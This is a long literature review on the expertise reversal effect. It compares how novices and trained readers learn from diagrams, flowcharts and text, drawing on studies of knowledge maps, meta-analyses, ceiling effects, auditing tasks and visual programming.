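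In 1992, Lambiotte and Dansereau tested knowledge maps as visual aids to a lecture. Each listener had a knowledge map, an outline, or only a list of terms. Afterwards the listeners recalled the lecture, and the researchers scored central ideas and details separately.

In their 2003 paper, *Effects of content representation and readers' prior knowledge*, Potelle and Rouet studied 47 students using a hypertext on social psychology. The students were aged 19 to 44 and had either little or considerable knowledge of the subject. Each navigated with a hierarchical map (which arranges topics under broader headings), a network map (which links related topics without ranking them) or an alphabetical list. In a 1999 study, Shapiro gave some people an interactive overview of a text's structure and gave others no overview.

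The table gives the effect sizes from Kalyuga's review. A positive number means that the format named first was better.

| Formats compared | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge map or list, central ideas | 0.61 | −0.85 | 37 and 37 |
| Knowledge map or list, details | 0.27 | −0.41 | 37 and 37 |
| Outline or list, central ideas | 0.29 | −1.05 | 37 and 37 |
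| Outline or list, details | 0.19 | −0.53 | 37 and 37 |
| Hierarchical map or network map | 0.84 | −0.73 | 18 and 15 |
| Alphabetical list or network map | 0.60 | −0.53 | 16 and 15 |
| Interactive overview or none | 1.17 | 0.38 | 46 and 46 |

The first row shows a crossover, with the map better for less knowledgeable listeners and the list better for the others. The difference between diagrams and text doesn't seem to explain this, because the outline, which contains no diagram, shows the same pattern and did at least as much harm as the map to those who knew more. The map and the outline both show how the lecture is organised, whereas the list leaves listeners to work this out, and people who knew the subject seem to have done better without being shown the organisation.

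The map and the outline were both compared with the same list, so subtracting the outline's effect sizes from the map's gives a rough comparison of the two. On central ideas, the map leads by about 0.3 for less knowledgeable listeners and about 0.2 for more knowledgeable ones. On details, it leads by about 0.1 in both groups. These differences are approximate because the standard deviations behind the effect sizes may differ, but they show no sign of a reversal. Drawing the structure was slightly better than writing it out for both groups, and knowledge affected only whether people needed the structure at all.

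Potelle and Rouet did not report a crossover for the hypertext maps, although the results look like one too. They found that the hierarchical map improved overall comprehension for students who knew little, though not their grasp of local points, and that the type of display had no effect on students who knew more. The figure of −0.73 does not contradict this, because it comes from 15 students divided between two maps, and with so few people an effect size would have to reach about 1.1 to be statistically significant. The safest reading is that the hierarchical map's advantage shrinks as students know more, with an uncertain hint that knowledgeable students may do better with the network.

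For beginners, the comparison of the network map with the alphabetical list may matter more. Alphabetical order doesn't show how topics are related, yet the less knowledgeable students did better with it than with the network, at least in this small sample. Drawing connections doesn't help someone who can't tell which of them are important. Calisir and Gurel reached a compatible conclusion in *Influence of text structure and prior knowledge of the learner* (2003). They judged that hierarchical hypertext best suits people without subject knowledge, probably because it makes the organisation of the material clear.

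Amadieu and colleagues studied the same two kinds of map using eye tracking and ratings of effort as well as tests. They recruited 24 employees of a Dutch university and divided them in half by their scores on ten questions about cell biology. The lower-scoring half averaged 1.8 correct answers and the higher-scoring half 6.2. To make the higher-scoring half more uniform, the researchers gave them a page to read about how a related virus infects horses.

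Everyone then spent 20 minutes reading 25 short texts, totaling about 1,200 words, on how HIV infects a cell. They opened each text by clicking on its box in the map and had to return to the map before opening another. In the hierarchical map, the layout showed which topics belonged together and the order of events. In the network map, lines connected related topics, but no labels showed whether one topic caused, followed or belonged to another. Before and after reading, participants judged 32 statements true or false. Half of the statements required a fact from a single text, and half required combining facts from two or three.

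The next table shows how many more statements of each kind participants judged correctly after studying, and how they rated the effort of understanding the map on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Less knowledge: hierarchy | Less knowledge: network | More knowledge: hierarchy | More knowledge: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on single facts (of 16) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Gain on combined facts (of 16) | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
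| Effort to understand the map | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

Amadieu and colleagues had expected the hierarchy to help only the people with less knowledge, but the more knowledgeable group also gained more on average with the hierarchy, and significantly more for single facts. The researchers conclude that the hierarchy helped the less knowledgeable group to combine facts. However, the p-value for that difference (the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect) was 0.036, and they had set a stricter limit of 0.025 for such comparisons. The only effect on learning that met their limit was therefore the more knowledgeable group's larger gain in single facts with the hierarchy.

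The ratings suggest why knowing biology did not make the network map a good choice. People with more knowledge found it about as hard to understand as everyone else did, presumably because biology does not teach anyone to interpret unlabelled lines. Their knowledge did help them decide where to look. During the first three minutes with the network map, they spent 54 percent of their viewing time on the boxes about the parts of the cell and the virus, which the rest of the material depended on, compared with 41 percent for the less knowledgeable group. The less knowledgeable group also reported feeling lost much more in the network than in the hierarchy, while the difference was not significant for the more knowledgeable group.

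The nomogram and HIV studies separate expertise in the notation from expertise in the subject better than most studies do. The apprentices had practised the notation, and a bare diagram became the best format for them. The university employees knew the subject but had no training in the notation, and they still benefited from a more guided layout. The contrast is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in material, length and the kind of help they added. The HIV study had just six people in each of its four groups, and its two maps had different numbers of lines. The researchers also suggest that the page about the horse virus may have given the more knowledgeable group a way of organising the material that happened to match the hierarchy.

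### Diagram alone or text alone

Few of these experiments gave one group a diagram without text and another text without a diagram. Dansereau's group came closest. In *Effects of Scripted Cooperation and Knowledge Maps*, Rewey, Dansereau and colleagues had 104 people learn two technical procedures from either a knowledge map or a text, working alone or in pairs. When they later wrote down what they remembered, those who had studied maps recalled more of the main and intermediate ideas. The benefit didn't carry over to a third procedure, which everyone studied alone as ordinary text.

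A second comparison, *Knowledge Maps and the Presentation of Related Information Domains* (Hall, Dansereau and Skaggs, 1992), found that students learned more from maps than from text, and felt better about studying, on one topic but not on another. A result for any single diagram is therefore a poor guide to diagrams in general. Both findings are also averages across students, so they don't show whether maps suited those who knew more or those who knew less.

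The other experiments can't be combined to show that experts learn more from a diagram than from text. Trained readers did better with a wiring diagram alone than with a diagram and text, and knowledgeable students in Mayer's experiments did about as well with text alone as with text and pictures. It would follow that experts learn more from a diagram if the combination were the same in both cases. But the text in the wiring study was written to explain a diagram, while Mayer's was a complete explanation with pictures added. A trained electrician might learn just as much from a well-written description of a circuit as from a drawing, but none of these studies tested this.

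Beginners did better with a diagram and text together than with either alone, but these results don't show whether a diagram alone or text alone is better for them. For example, if beginners scored 70 with both and 50 with only the diagram, a score of either 40 or 60 with only the text would fit the findings.

The experiments also cover a limited range of materials and people. The trained apprentices had 45 seconds with each chart, and the HIV material was shorter than many newspaper articles. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes is far larger than any display described here, and the gas-law study suggests that size can change which format suits knowledgeable people. The "experts" were apprentices after a few training sessions, pupils who had done well on a science test, or university staff who could answer six out of ten questions about cells. None of them had spent years reading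 the kind of diagram they were tested on, or had to act on what they learned, as an engineer or auditor does.

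## How firm the reversal is across studies

Most of the experiments so far are small, and some of their results conflict. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, so one unusual result matters less. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect in 2025, *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. It pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers. It compared teaching that gives learners a lot of support, such as worked examples, with teaching that gives them little, such as problems they have to solve by themselves.

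### The average result

Beginners learned more with high support (an effect size of 0.505), and more knowledgeable learners learned more with low support (−0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support did better than about 69 percent of beginners with low support, and the average knowledgeable learner with low support did better than about 67 percent of those with high support. This is a crossover, since high support hurt knowledgeable learners nearly as much as it helped beginners.

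However, studies with very different results can produce the same average. If support had an effect of −0.86 on knowledgeable learners in half of the studies and no effect in the rest, the average would still be −0.43. Learning & the Brain reports that the reversal is weaker in languages and the humanities and strongest in higher education, although few studies have looked at primary schools.

The meta-analysis also compared amounts of support, not diagrams with text. The text on a wiring diagram is a form of support, so the trainees who no longer needed it fit the pattern. But it's not clear whether a bare diagram gives more or less support than prose written to stand alone. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence for explaining less to people who know more, but it gives little evidence on whether the remaining explanation should be a diagram or text.

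An earlier meta-analysis with one of the same researchers, *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021), examined whether people who already know more about a subject also learn more. It covered 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. One of its measures of learning was the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieves. Someone who goes from 80 to 90 on a test out of 100 has a normalised gain of one half.

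In the 69 studies that allowed this calculation, the average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was −0.059, which is not significantly different from zero. But the results varied widely. Prior knowledge helped learning a great deal in some studies and hindered it in others, and the researchers expect 95 percent of future correlations to fall between −0.688 and 0.621.

Expertise reversal would produce some of this variation, because knowledge should help most when the teaching leaves a lot to the learner. Simonsmeier and colleagues found that knowledge was more of an advantage when the teaching demanded more thought, and that the level of demand accounted for about 14 percent of the variation between results.

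They also found that people with more knowledge gained more when the teaching included written material (a correlation of 0.219). Without written material, the correlation was −0.194, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers know of no theory that predicts this, and the studies with written material may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result gives no reason to think that knowledgeable people learn badly from text.

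### What a ceiling does to the scores

Suppose that adding text to a diagram raises everyone's score by 20 points, and that with the diagram alone, beginners score 40 and trained readers score 90, but the maximum score is 100.

| | Diagram alone | With text, if the test had no limit | With text, on the real test | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Trained readers | 90 | 110 | 100 | 10 |

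The text helped both groups equally, but the test makes it look half as useful to trained readers. If trained readers had scored 100 with the diagram alone, the text would have seemed useless to them. Researchers would then report a narrowing that exists only because the test was too easy, which is called a ceiling effect.

A ceiling on test scores can't turn a benefit into a loss, because readers who do better with the text still score higher or tie at 100. A crossover is therefore safer evidence than a narrowing of the benefit. But a ceiling can hide a crossover. For example, trained readers who would have scored 120 with the bare diagram and 105 with the text would score 100 with both.

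Whether a benefit shrinks with expertise can also depend on how researchers calculate it. If text raises beginners from 40 to 60 and trained readers from 90 to 95, the benefit falls from 20 points to 5, but as a normalised gain it rises from one third to one half. In real data, Simonsmeier and colleagues found an average correlation between prior knowledge and gains of −0.059 with the normalised gain and −0.263 with the plain difference in scores. They expected ceiling effects to cause a difference of this kind.

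*Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* reports a likely ceiling effect in a direct comparison of visual and text-based tasks. When the researchers compared the strongest and weakest quarters of the children, the difference between the formats seemed to depend on ability on the easier tasks. But the strongest children averaged 9.0 out of 10 with the visual aid and 9.5 with text, and the researchers attributed the pattern to the lack of room to score higher. Scores on the harder tasks, where the strongest children should have had more room, did not support a reversal.

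### Dividing people into novices and experts

Researchers often divide people into novices and experts at the median, the middle score on a knowledge test. If the median falls between 5 and 6 on a ten-question test, someone with 6 correct answers is grouped with someone who has 10 rather than with someone who has 5. This loss of information shrinks the correlation between knowledge and another measure by about 20 percent if knowledge follows a bell curve. Simonsmeier and colleagues corrected for this in the studies they collected.

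The median also depends on who takes part in each study, so a meta-analysis that averages results for "high-knowledge" learners may combine people who know very different amounts.

Comparing how much low and high scorers improve is also difficult. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), some children learned by teaching a robot and others practised alone. Among those who taught the robot, children with low first scores improved more than children with high ones, but the researchers didn't find this among those who practised alone. In a game about parts of the body, low scorers had a median gain of 2 by a later test, while high scorers had a median loss of 1.

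Changes in scores alone can't show that teaching a robot suits beginners and harms everyone else. Scores are partly luck, so high first scores tend to fall on the next test and low ones tend to rise. High scorers also have less room to improve. Showing that the best method depends on knowledge would require comparing low scorers who taught the robot with low scorers who practised alone, doing the same for high scorers, and testing whether the difference between methods varies between the two groups.

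### Small studies and missing results

Journals tend to prefer significant results, and this publication bias distorts the evidence most when studies are small. With 30 people split into two groups, as in the later stage of the wiring study, an effect size has to reach about 0.75 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3, only studies that overestimated it by a factor of at least two and a half would reach significance. A meta-analysis of those studies would find a large and consistent effect.

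Research on how people learn physical skills suggests how much selective reporting can inflate an effect. In many of these experiments, one group of learners chooses some aspect of their practice, and a second group has to follow the first group's choices. *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature* notes that an ordinary reading of these experiments suggests a clear benefit from choosing. But *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* (McKay, 2023) reports that every model that accounted for selective reporting put the true average benefit at small or possibly zero. The expertise reversal effect might not shrink as much, but dozens of agreeing studies are not enough to rule that out.

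Simonsmeier and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in their own collection. Other researchers sent them 1,252 unpublished effect sizes, which were very similar to the published ones. However, a study that reports how prior knowledge relates to learning can be published whatever the answer. In a study of expertise reversal, the reversal is the main result, so researchers are more tempted to leave out a failure to find it. Learning & the Brain reports the 2025 averages without correcting for publication bias, so they may be too high.

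In *Who regulates?*, a study of support for people learning with a computer, the effect of support on comprehension depended on prior knowledge, but the effects on recall and on applying the material to new problems did not. The active-processing account could explain the difference between comprehension and recall, but the comprehension result could also be a false positive. If researchers run three independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent.

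Some studies also fail to find the advantage that is supposed to reverse. Zhang (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, gave 146 university students text and graphics that were either integrated or separate. The integrated format did not improve recall or comprehension, and students did not find it less demanding. The study didn't compare novices with experts, so it isn't a failed replication of the reversal. But if placing text on a diagram doesn't help beginners, training has no advantage to remove. Two tests described earlier come closer to failed replications, though neither repeated an earlier experiment exactly. Harsch and colleagues found no robust interaction among readers of program code, and the gas-law crossover did not return in the same form.

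### An aid that slowed novices and sped up experts

The 2025 average favours giving knowledgeable people less guidance, but they sometimes do better with more. In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an augmented-reality headset, which draws computer images over the wearer's view. Nineteen novices and seven experts guided a biopsy needle to small hidden targets in a gel model of a pelvis. The experts were two senior surgeons, four doctors in specialist training and a medical student who had done several biopsies under supervision.

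The headset had three visual aids. A window made the body's surface partly transparent to show the anatomy inside, colours showed how close the needle was, and a line showed where it was pointing. Each person made 24 attempts, three with each combination of the aids, including none. The researchers measured how long each attempt took, how far the needle ended from the target's centre, and how often the person pulled it back a long way.

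Novices took about 28 percent longer with only the window than with no aids (a time ratio of 1.281). Experts took about 12 percent less time with the window on than with it off (0.877). These ratios are not directly comparable as halves of a crossover, because the novices' ratio is for the window by itself, while the experts' ratio averages over attempts with and without the other aids. The novices' figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 62 percent longer.

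A direct test, which is more informative, showed that the window's effect on time differed between the groups (p = 0.029). Its effect on how often people pulled the needle back also differed (p = 0.010), and experts did this about half as often with the window on. The researchers found no such difference in how close people got to the target. The result therefore concerns only speed and smoothness, and it depends on only seven experts.

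This result also doesn't contradict the idea that experts suffer from text that repeats what they know. The window gave the surgeons new information, the position of structures they couldn't otherwise see. Novices presumably had to work out what they were looking at first. The line had the more familiar pattern, reducing the novices' final error by about 13 percent with no detectable effect on the experts' accuracy or speed. Whether an addition helps experts seems to depend on whether it gives them new information they can interpret, rather than on how much it adds to the display.

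The experiment measured how people performed while they had the aids, whereas most of the classic studies tested afterwards what people had learned. How much an aid speeds up or slows down a task may not reflect how much people learn from it.

### What ratings can and can't show

Novices in the needle study found the tasks easier with the colours and rated them as helpful, but their final error was about 14 percent larger with the colours than without. Studies that only ask people what they think of a format may therefore be misleading about how well it works.

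In *I don't know anything about laptops!*, Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) had 251 people chat with a scripted adviser about buying a laptop. For each part of the laptop, the adviser recommended a specification, such as 8 to 16 GB of memory. Depending on the group, it gave the specification alone, or added a category such as "mid-range", a sentence explaining what the part does, or both. People then rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the average ratings for the shortest and fullest versions.

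| | Novices: specification only | Novices: both additions | Experts: specification only | Experts: both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I learned something new" | 2.86 | 3.97 | 2.87 | 3.20 |
| "The amount of information was right" | 3.10 | 3.91 | 3.26 | 3.96 |

Novices' ratings rose significantly on both questions, while none of the experts' ratings differed significantly between the versions. Schott and colleagues conclude that one version with both additions can serve everyone. The ratings of learning look like a narrowing. But experts' satisfaction with the amount of information rose almost as much as novices' did, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that experts were indifferent. The ratings don't suggest that the extra text bothered them.

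Each addition was one or two short phrases, which an expert could easily skim, and all the versions were text. The researchers also didn't test whether people understood the specifications or would have chosen a better laptop, so experts could have rated a long explanation just as highly and still learned less from it.

The experts in this study had rated their own knowledge of laptops at 5 or more out of 7. When the researchers asked what else would have helped, 15 percent of these experts mentioned confusion about technical terms or about what the parts do, compared with 49 percent of the novices. Some of the experts may have been closer to novices, and including them would make experts and novices look more alike than they are. The researchers cite earlier work in which self-ratings correlated with test results, but they recommend adding an objective test. Simonsmeier and colleagues excluded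 self-ratings from their meta-analysis.

### Recent work on text and pictures

A meta-analysis of only those experiments that compare text with pictures at different levels of knowledge would be more useful here than one on support in general. The recent reviews don't quite answer the question. *Multimedia effects in testing* pooled 158 effect sizes from 42 studies of pictures in tests and problem solving, and found that the type of picture was critical. An average for all pictures therefore means little, because it combines decorative pictures with informative ones. Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* describes another meta-analysis, which found a moderate overall benefit from following Mayer's principles for combining words and pictures. In 2024, Mayer called for research that specifies for whom each principle works and under what conditions.

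Studies still disagree about which format works best for beginners. In *Learning from different multimedia representation formats* (2025), students used still pictures, an animation or a simulation to learn how to generate electricity. Those who knew less physics learned most from the animation, while the format made no difference to those who knew more, so the animation's advantage narrowed but did not reverse. In Kalyuga's comparison of static and animated worked examples, however, the less knowledgeable students did better with the static ones.

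*The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes the findings on expertise reversal as contradictory. It cites research on learning mathematical argumentation in which worked examples especially helped students who knew more. One suggested reason is that these students could pick out the relevant parts of an example and connect them with what they knew, which students with less knowledge may not be able to do.

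## Auditors, analysts, programmers and policymakers reading diagrams and text

A company can document its purchasing procedure as a flowchart or as a page of text. Some of the people who need the document read flowcharts every week, while others have never learned the symbols. Auditors use it, for example, to find a point where someone could pay the same invoice twice. Researchers in software engineering and accounting have therefore compared diagrams with stand-alone text, which laboratory experiments on learning rarely did. Many participants in the software and accounting studies were students standing in for professionals, but the documents resembled those that people use at work.

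### Flowcharts or numbered steps

Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012), in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, tested 196 university students. The 155 students in Eindhoven and Berlin, who had learned to read flowcharts in postgraduate courses, stood in for business analysts. The 41 in Sydney came from many subjects and stood in for business users, who have to read process descriptions without training.

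The documents described how the project office of a fictional financial company runs its projects. One version used Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard kind of flowchart. Rounded boxes show the activities, arrows show their order, diamonds mark decisions, and each person or department has a separate lane. The other version used written use cases, which list who does what in numbered steps, followed by the exceptions. For example, if the project team finds errors while reviewing a document in step 4, exception 4a sends the process back to step 2. In a flowchart, the same exception is a diamond with an arrow back to an earlier box. The researchers checked that the two versions contained the same information.

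The students answered the same six multiple-choice questions three times, first after reading only about the company's services, which contained none of the answers, then after reading one version of the documents, and finally after reading the other. The order of the two versions was random for each student. The table shows the average number of correct answers across the Eindhoven and Berlin students, weighted by group size.

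| | Before either version | After one version | After both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, flowcharts first (19 people) | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Untrained, text first (22) | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |
| Trained, flowcharts first (87) | 1.93 | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| Trained, text first (68) | 1.75 | 2.74 | 3.10 |

All four groups started with about two correct answers, so the trained students seem to have known no more about the company's procedures than the others. Their advantage was that they could read the notation, and this study separates that skill from subject knowledge better than the wiring-diagram studies did.

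Reading the text first reliably raised scores in both groups, but reading the flowcharts first did so only for the trained students. The untrained students who read the flowcharts first improved by 0.42 of a question. That gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154), although a group of 19 is too small to show that they learned nothing.

The direct comparison does not establish that text is better than flowcharts for untrained readers. Untrained students gained 0.82 of a question from the text, about twice as much as from the flowcharts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.235). Trained students gained more from the flowcharts (1.40) than from the text (0.99), but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and so reach significance more easily.

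The averages cross over, with text ahead by 0.4 for untrained students and flowcharts ahead by 0.4 for trained ones. Ottensooser and colleagues did not report a test of this difference between the groups. A rough calculation from the spread of their published gains puts it at about 1.5 times its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically move it. It would need to be about twice the standard error to be statistically significant.

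Students who read the most fiction gained more from the use cases and less from the flowcharts. How comfortable students said they were with either format did not predict their gains, which is another reason not to choose a format by asking people which one they like.

### Text before the diagram

The order of the two versions made a large difference to untrained students. Those who read the text and then the flowcharts averaged 3.55 correct answers at the end, about one standard deviation more than the 2.53 averaged by those who read the flowcharts first.

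After reading the text, untrained students gained another 0.87 of a question from the flowcharts (p = 0.0003), which had done little for beginners on their own. The text may have helped them interpret the flowcharts, since someone who has read that the team returns to step 2 after finding an error can recognise the arrow that leads back. Practice with the questions is unlikely to explain the gain, because the students who started with the flowcharts also answered three times and barely improved on their last attempt.

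The text added almost nothing for untrained students who had already struggled with the flowcharts, which is harder to explain. They had learned little from the flowcharts, so the text should have helped them about as much as it helped those who read it first. They may have lost interest, or repeated their earlier answers without checking them. Ottensooser and colleagues suggest that a diagram can strengthen what people learn from text, but that the reverse may not be true. The group had only 19 people, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

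Trained students did slightly worse after the text was added to the flowcharts, falling from 3.33 to 3.13, but the drop was not significant. The researchers suggest that the text may have confused these students because they knew flowcharts well but were unfamiliar with the format of the use cases. This differs from the expertise reversal effect, in which text harms experts because they already know what it says.

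For a document with a mixed readership, the total gains are more useful than the separate steps. Untrained students' scores rose by 1.69 with text followed by flowcharts and by 0.42 with flowcharts alone. For trained students, the gains were 1.35 and 1.40. Adding the text first therefore helped untrained students a great deal and barely reduced trained students' gains, although it gave them more to read.

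The text and the flowcharts were on different pages, so the experiment did not test the integrated format. Untrained readers might have done even better with short explanations beside the arrows and diamonds. Trained readers could have found such explanations harder to skip than separate text.

### Four tasks from auditing

An auditor may need to find one step in a procedure or judge how the whole procedure could fail. *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types* (Ritchi, Jans and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the better format depends on the task, as the theory of cognitive fit predicts.

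The researchers analysed results from 167 of the 345 people who completed the experiment online. They excluded people who finished in under half an hour, took more than two hours, or gave inconsistent or unusual results. About half of the remaining participants described themselves as experts. The researchers had looked for experts in professional networks on LinkedIn and Xing. The experts were about 35 on average, and the novices were mostly students of about 20 who had taken courses in process analysis, auditing or accounting systems.

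The materials described how a warehouse receives goods and how a chain of shops orders and pays for its stock. Each person received one process as a BPMN flowchart and the other as a single paragraph of text. For each process, they did four tasks:

- **Search:** answer questions such as what happens after a clerk marks an invoice as payable, and list six activities in order.
- **Inference:** decide whether the answer to a question is yes, no or unknown, such as whether a shop can receive goods immediately after ordering them.
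- **Problem solving:** without the document, name the risks in a situation and the controls that would reduce them. In one case, goods had gone into stock although nobody had approved the delivery.
- **Recall:** fill in missing words in a description of the process, also without the document.

The next table gives the average scores for the ordering and payment process, the longer of the two. The problem-solving score is the number of acceptable answers a person gave, up to 26.

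| | Experts: flowchart | Experts: text | Novices: flowchart | Novices: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (of 20) | 18.30 | 11.79 | 16.70 | 10.29 |
| Inference (of 10) | 7.73 | 6.39 | 6.85 | 6.09 |
| Problem solving (of 26) | 6.91 | 9.37 | 6.40 | 6.31 |
| Recall (of 17) | 10.32 | 13.76 | 8.83 | 12.24 |

On the search task, the flowchart's advantage was about 6.5 points for experts and 6.4 for novices. The effect sizes were about 2.7 and 2.2, larger than any in the wiring studies. On the recall task, the text's advantage was 3.4 points for both groups. The better format therefore depended on the task, and its advantage was almost the same size for experts and novices.

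The flowchart's advantage in searching was smaller for the warehouse process, at 3.3 points for experts and 2.3 for novices. The text describing that process was 136 words long, compared with 255 for ordering and payment. Experts searching the text scored 14.87 on the shorter process and 11.79 on the longer one, but with the flowchart they scored about 18 on both. Longer text may be harder to search, but the two processes also had different questions, so length may not be the only cause.

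The flowchart also improved inference on the longer process, but not significantly on the shorter one. On the longer process, participants answered the inference questions faster with the text but made more mistakes. They may have settled for an answer sooner because checking it meant rereading a long paragraph.

### How the tests favoured each format

The recall task used the text version of each process with words removed. For example, participants had to write what kind of note a truck driver hands over at the goods department. Only those who had studied the text, rather than the flowchart, had already seen the whole sentence. Ritchi and colleagues accepted synonyms, which made the comparison less unfair, but the result still may not show that people remember a process better after reading about it. Asking both groups to explain the process in their own words, or to draw it, would have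 been a better test.

The search task may have favoured the flowchart in a similar way. Participants had to list six activities in order, and a flowchart shows each activity as a labelled box with an arrow to the next. Those with the text had to find the activities in a dense paragraph before ordering them. But the search result is more relevant to auditors' work, because auditors do look up what happens next, while few have to restore missing words to a paragraph.

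The researchers suggest that auditors might use text while planning an audit, when they need a general understanding of the company, and diagrams when checking whether a particular control exists. The planning advice is based on the recall task, so the evidence for it is considerably weaker than the evidence for using diagrams to look things up. The recall speed results are also unreliable, because the published average times are identical for the two processes in all four groups, which suggests a copying error.

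### Whether experts needed a different format

For each process and task, Ritchi and colleagues tested whether the format's effect on scores depended on expertise. In seven of the eight tests, the effect did not differ significantly between experts and novices. The exception was problem solving on the longer process (p = 0.038), where experts scored 9.37 after reading the text and 6.91 after studying the flowchart, while novices scored about the same with either format.

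In their introduction, the researchers write that text gave experts better results in problem solving. In their analysis, however, they reject the hypothesis that text suits this task, because format had no significant effect on either process when experts and novices were taken together. The claim in the introduction seems to be based on the one significant interaction. If the eight tests were independent and there were no real interactions, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 34 percent. Experts also scored slightly higher with text on the shorter process, but the interaction was not significant there.

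If the exception is real, it counts against the idea that experts do best with a diagram alone. The text may have helped experts because it gave details they could connect with risks they knew from their work. A novice could read the same details without seeing why they mattered. But this explanation came after the result, and only a new experiment could show whether the result holds.

The experts and novices also differed less than one would expect from those labels. Experts rated their familiarity with diagrams at 5.74 out of 7, and novices rated theirs at 4.94. About 87 percent of the novices had already used diagrams to document a process. Experts rated their knowledge of the two processes no higher than novices did. The comparison therefore shows little about people who know a subject well but can't read its diagrams, or about people who don't know the subject and can't read the diagrams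 either.

This helps reconcile the results with those from Sydney. Most of the novices in the auditing experiment had experience with process diagrams, so they were more like the trained students in Eindhoven and Berlin than the untrained ones. They could use a flowchart to search because they knew what an arrow or a diamond meant. Someone without this knowledge might not gain the same 6 points, or might need a short introduction to the symbols before gaining anything.

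### Programmers reading diagrams of code

A computer program can also be written as text or drawn as a diagram. Much of the research on programmers concerns conditional logic, such as "if the room is hot and the window is closed, turn on the fan". A programmer may need to work forwards from the conditions to what the program will do, or backwards from an action to the conditions that would cause it.

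Green and Petre (1992), in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, compared textual programs with programs in LabVIEW, a visual language whose programs look like circuit diagrams. LabVIEW can express conditional logic in forms suited to forward or backward reasoning, so they could test whether people did better when the form matched the question. The results did not support the common claim that visual programs are naturally easier to understand.

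According to Arab's (2017) course slides, the participants in Green and Petre's *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* included electronics designers who were thoroughly familiar with circuit diagrams. People were fastest when they compared two textual programs and slowest when they compared two graphical ones. Green and Petre argued that the structure of the graphics was harder to scan.

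Knowing a similar notation was therefore not enough to make the diagrams easier than text. This complicates the notation-literacy account, which would lead us to expect electronics designers to do well with diagrams that resemble circuits. But the resemblance is limited, because a program diagram has to show which of several actions follows from a combination of conditions, as well as how parts connect. Someone who can read circuit diagrams may still have to learn how the program diagram expresses "if" and "otherwise".

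Moher and colleagues reached a similar result in 1993 with Petri nets, diagrams that show how a process moves from one state to another. Ottensooser and colleagues report that the Petri nets were no better than text on any of the tasks and considerably worse on several. Layout also mattered. Experienced readers use spacing and grouping as clues to what a diagram means, even where these have no meaning under the formal rules. Beginners are less likely to notice such clues or know how to interpret them.

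*Evaluation Issues for Visual Programming Languages* describes both groups of researchers as rejecting the claim that diagrams are inherently better than text. Their findings don't establish that text is inherently better either. In a table of 18 earlier comparisons, Ritchi and colleagues list eight in which people were more accurate with the visual format, three with text, and two with a combination. The other five were inconclusive. This count somewhat overstates the advantage of diagrams, because in one of the eight comparisons favoring the visual format, people received a diagram in addition to the text.

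Differences in the task can't explain all of the disagreement. Four of the 18 studies compared a diagram with pseudocode, a simplified form of program text, on questions about conditional logic. People were more accurate with a decision tree or a flowchart than with the text, but less accurate with a Petri net and slower with LabVIEW. A result for one kind of diagram therefore doesn't establish whether diagrams in general suit a task. This agrees with Petre's later conclusion that the conventions experts expect matter more than the choice between text and pictures.

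Programmers also spend years reading text in a programming language, while a diagram may be new to them. An experiment with programmers can therefore favour text, just as one with electricians can favour wiring diagrams. In both cases, the people called experts have practised one format much more than the other.

### When text is a set of lists

Text varies in quality as much as diagrams do. Haisjackl and Zugal (2015), in *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models*, studied a case in which they expected text to be easier. A declarative model gives the rules a process must obey and lets people choose any order of steps that follows them. For example, it might require someone to test software at some point after changing it, but not necessarily as the next step.

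Knowing ordinary flowcharts could make a declarative diagram harder to understand. An arrow in a flowchart means "do this next", but a similar arrow in a declarative diagram can mean "do this at some point afterwards". The researchers thought a text version might avoid this confusion because it would contain no familiar symbols with new meanings.

Nine students at the University of Innsbruck took part. They had attended a lecture on declarative models and done assignments with them, and they had a sheet explaining the rules. Each student worked with one model as a diagram and another as text. The models described fixing software bugs and a worker's duties at an electronics company.

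The students answered 79 percent of the questions correctly with diagrams and 74 percent with text. They took an average of 28 minutes with the diagram and 37 with the text for one model, and 15 and 24 minutes for the other. They also rated the diagrams as less demanding. One sentence in the discussion states that the diagrams took more effort, but the researchers' figures and conclusions show the opposite.

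With nine students, the difference in accuracy is too small to support a general conclusion. Students scored higher with the text on one model (82 percent versus 77) and much higher with the diagram on the other (82 percent versus 63). Most mistakes came from misunderstanding the questions or definitions rather than from the format. The difference in time is more consistent, since students were faster on average with the diagram for both models.

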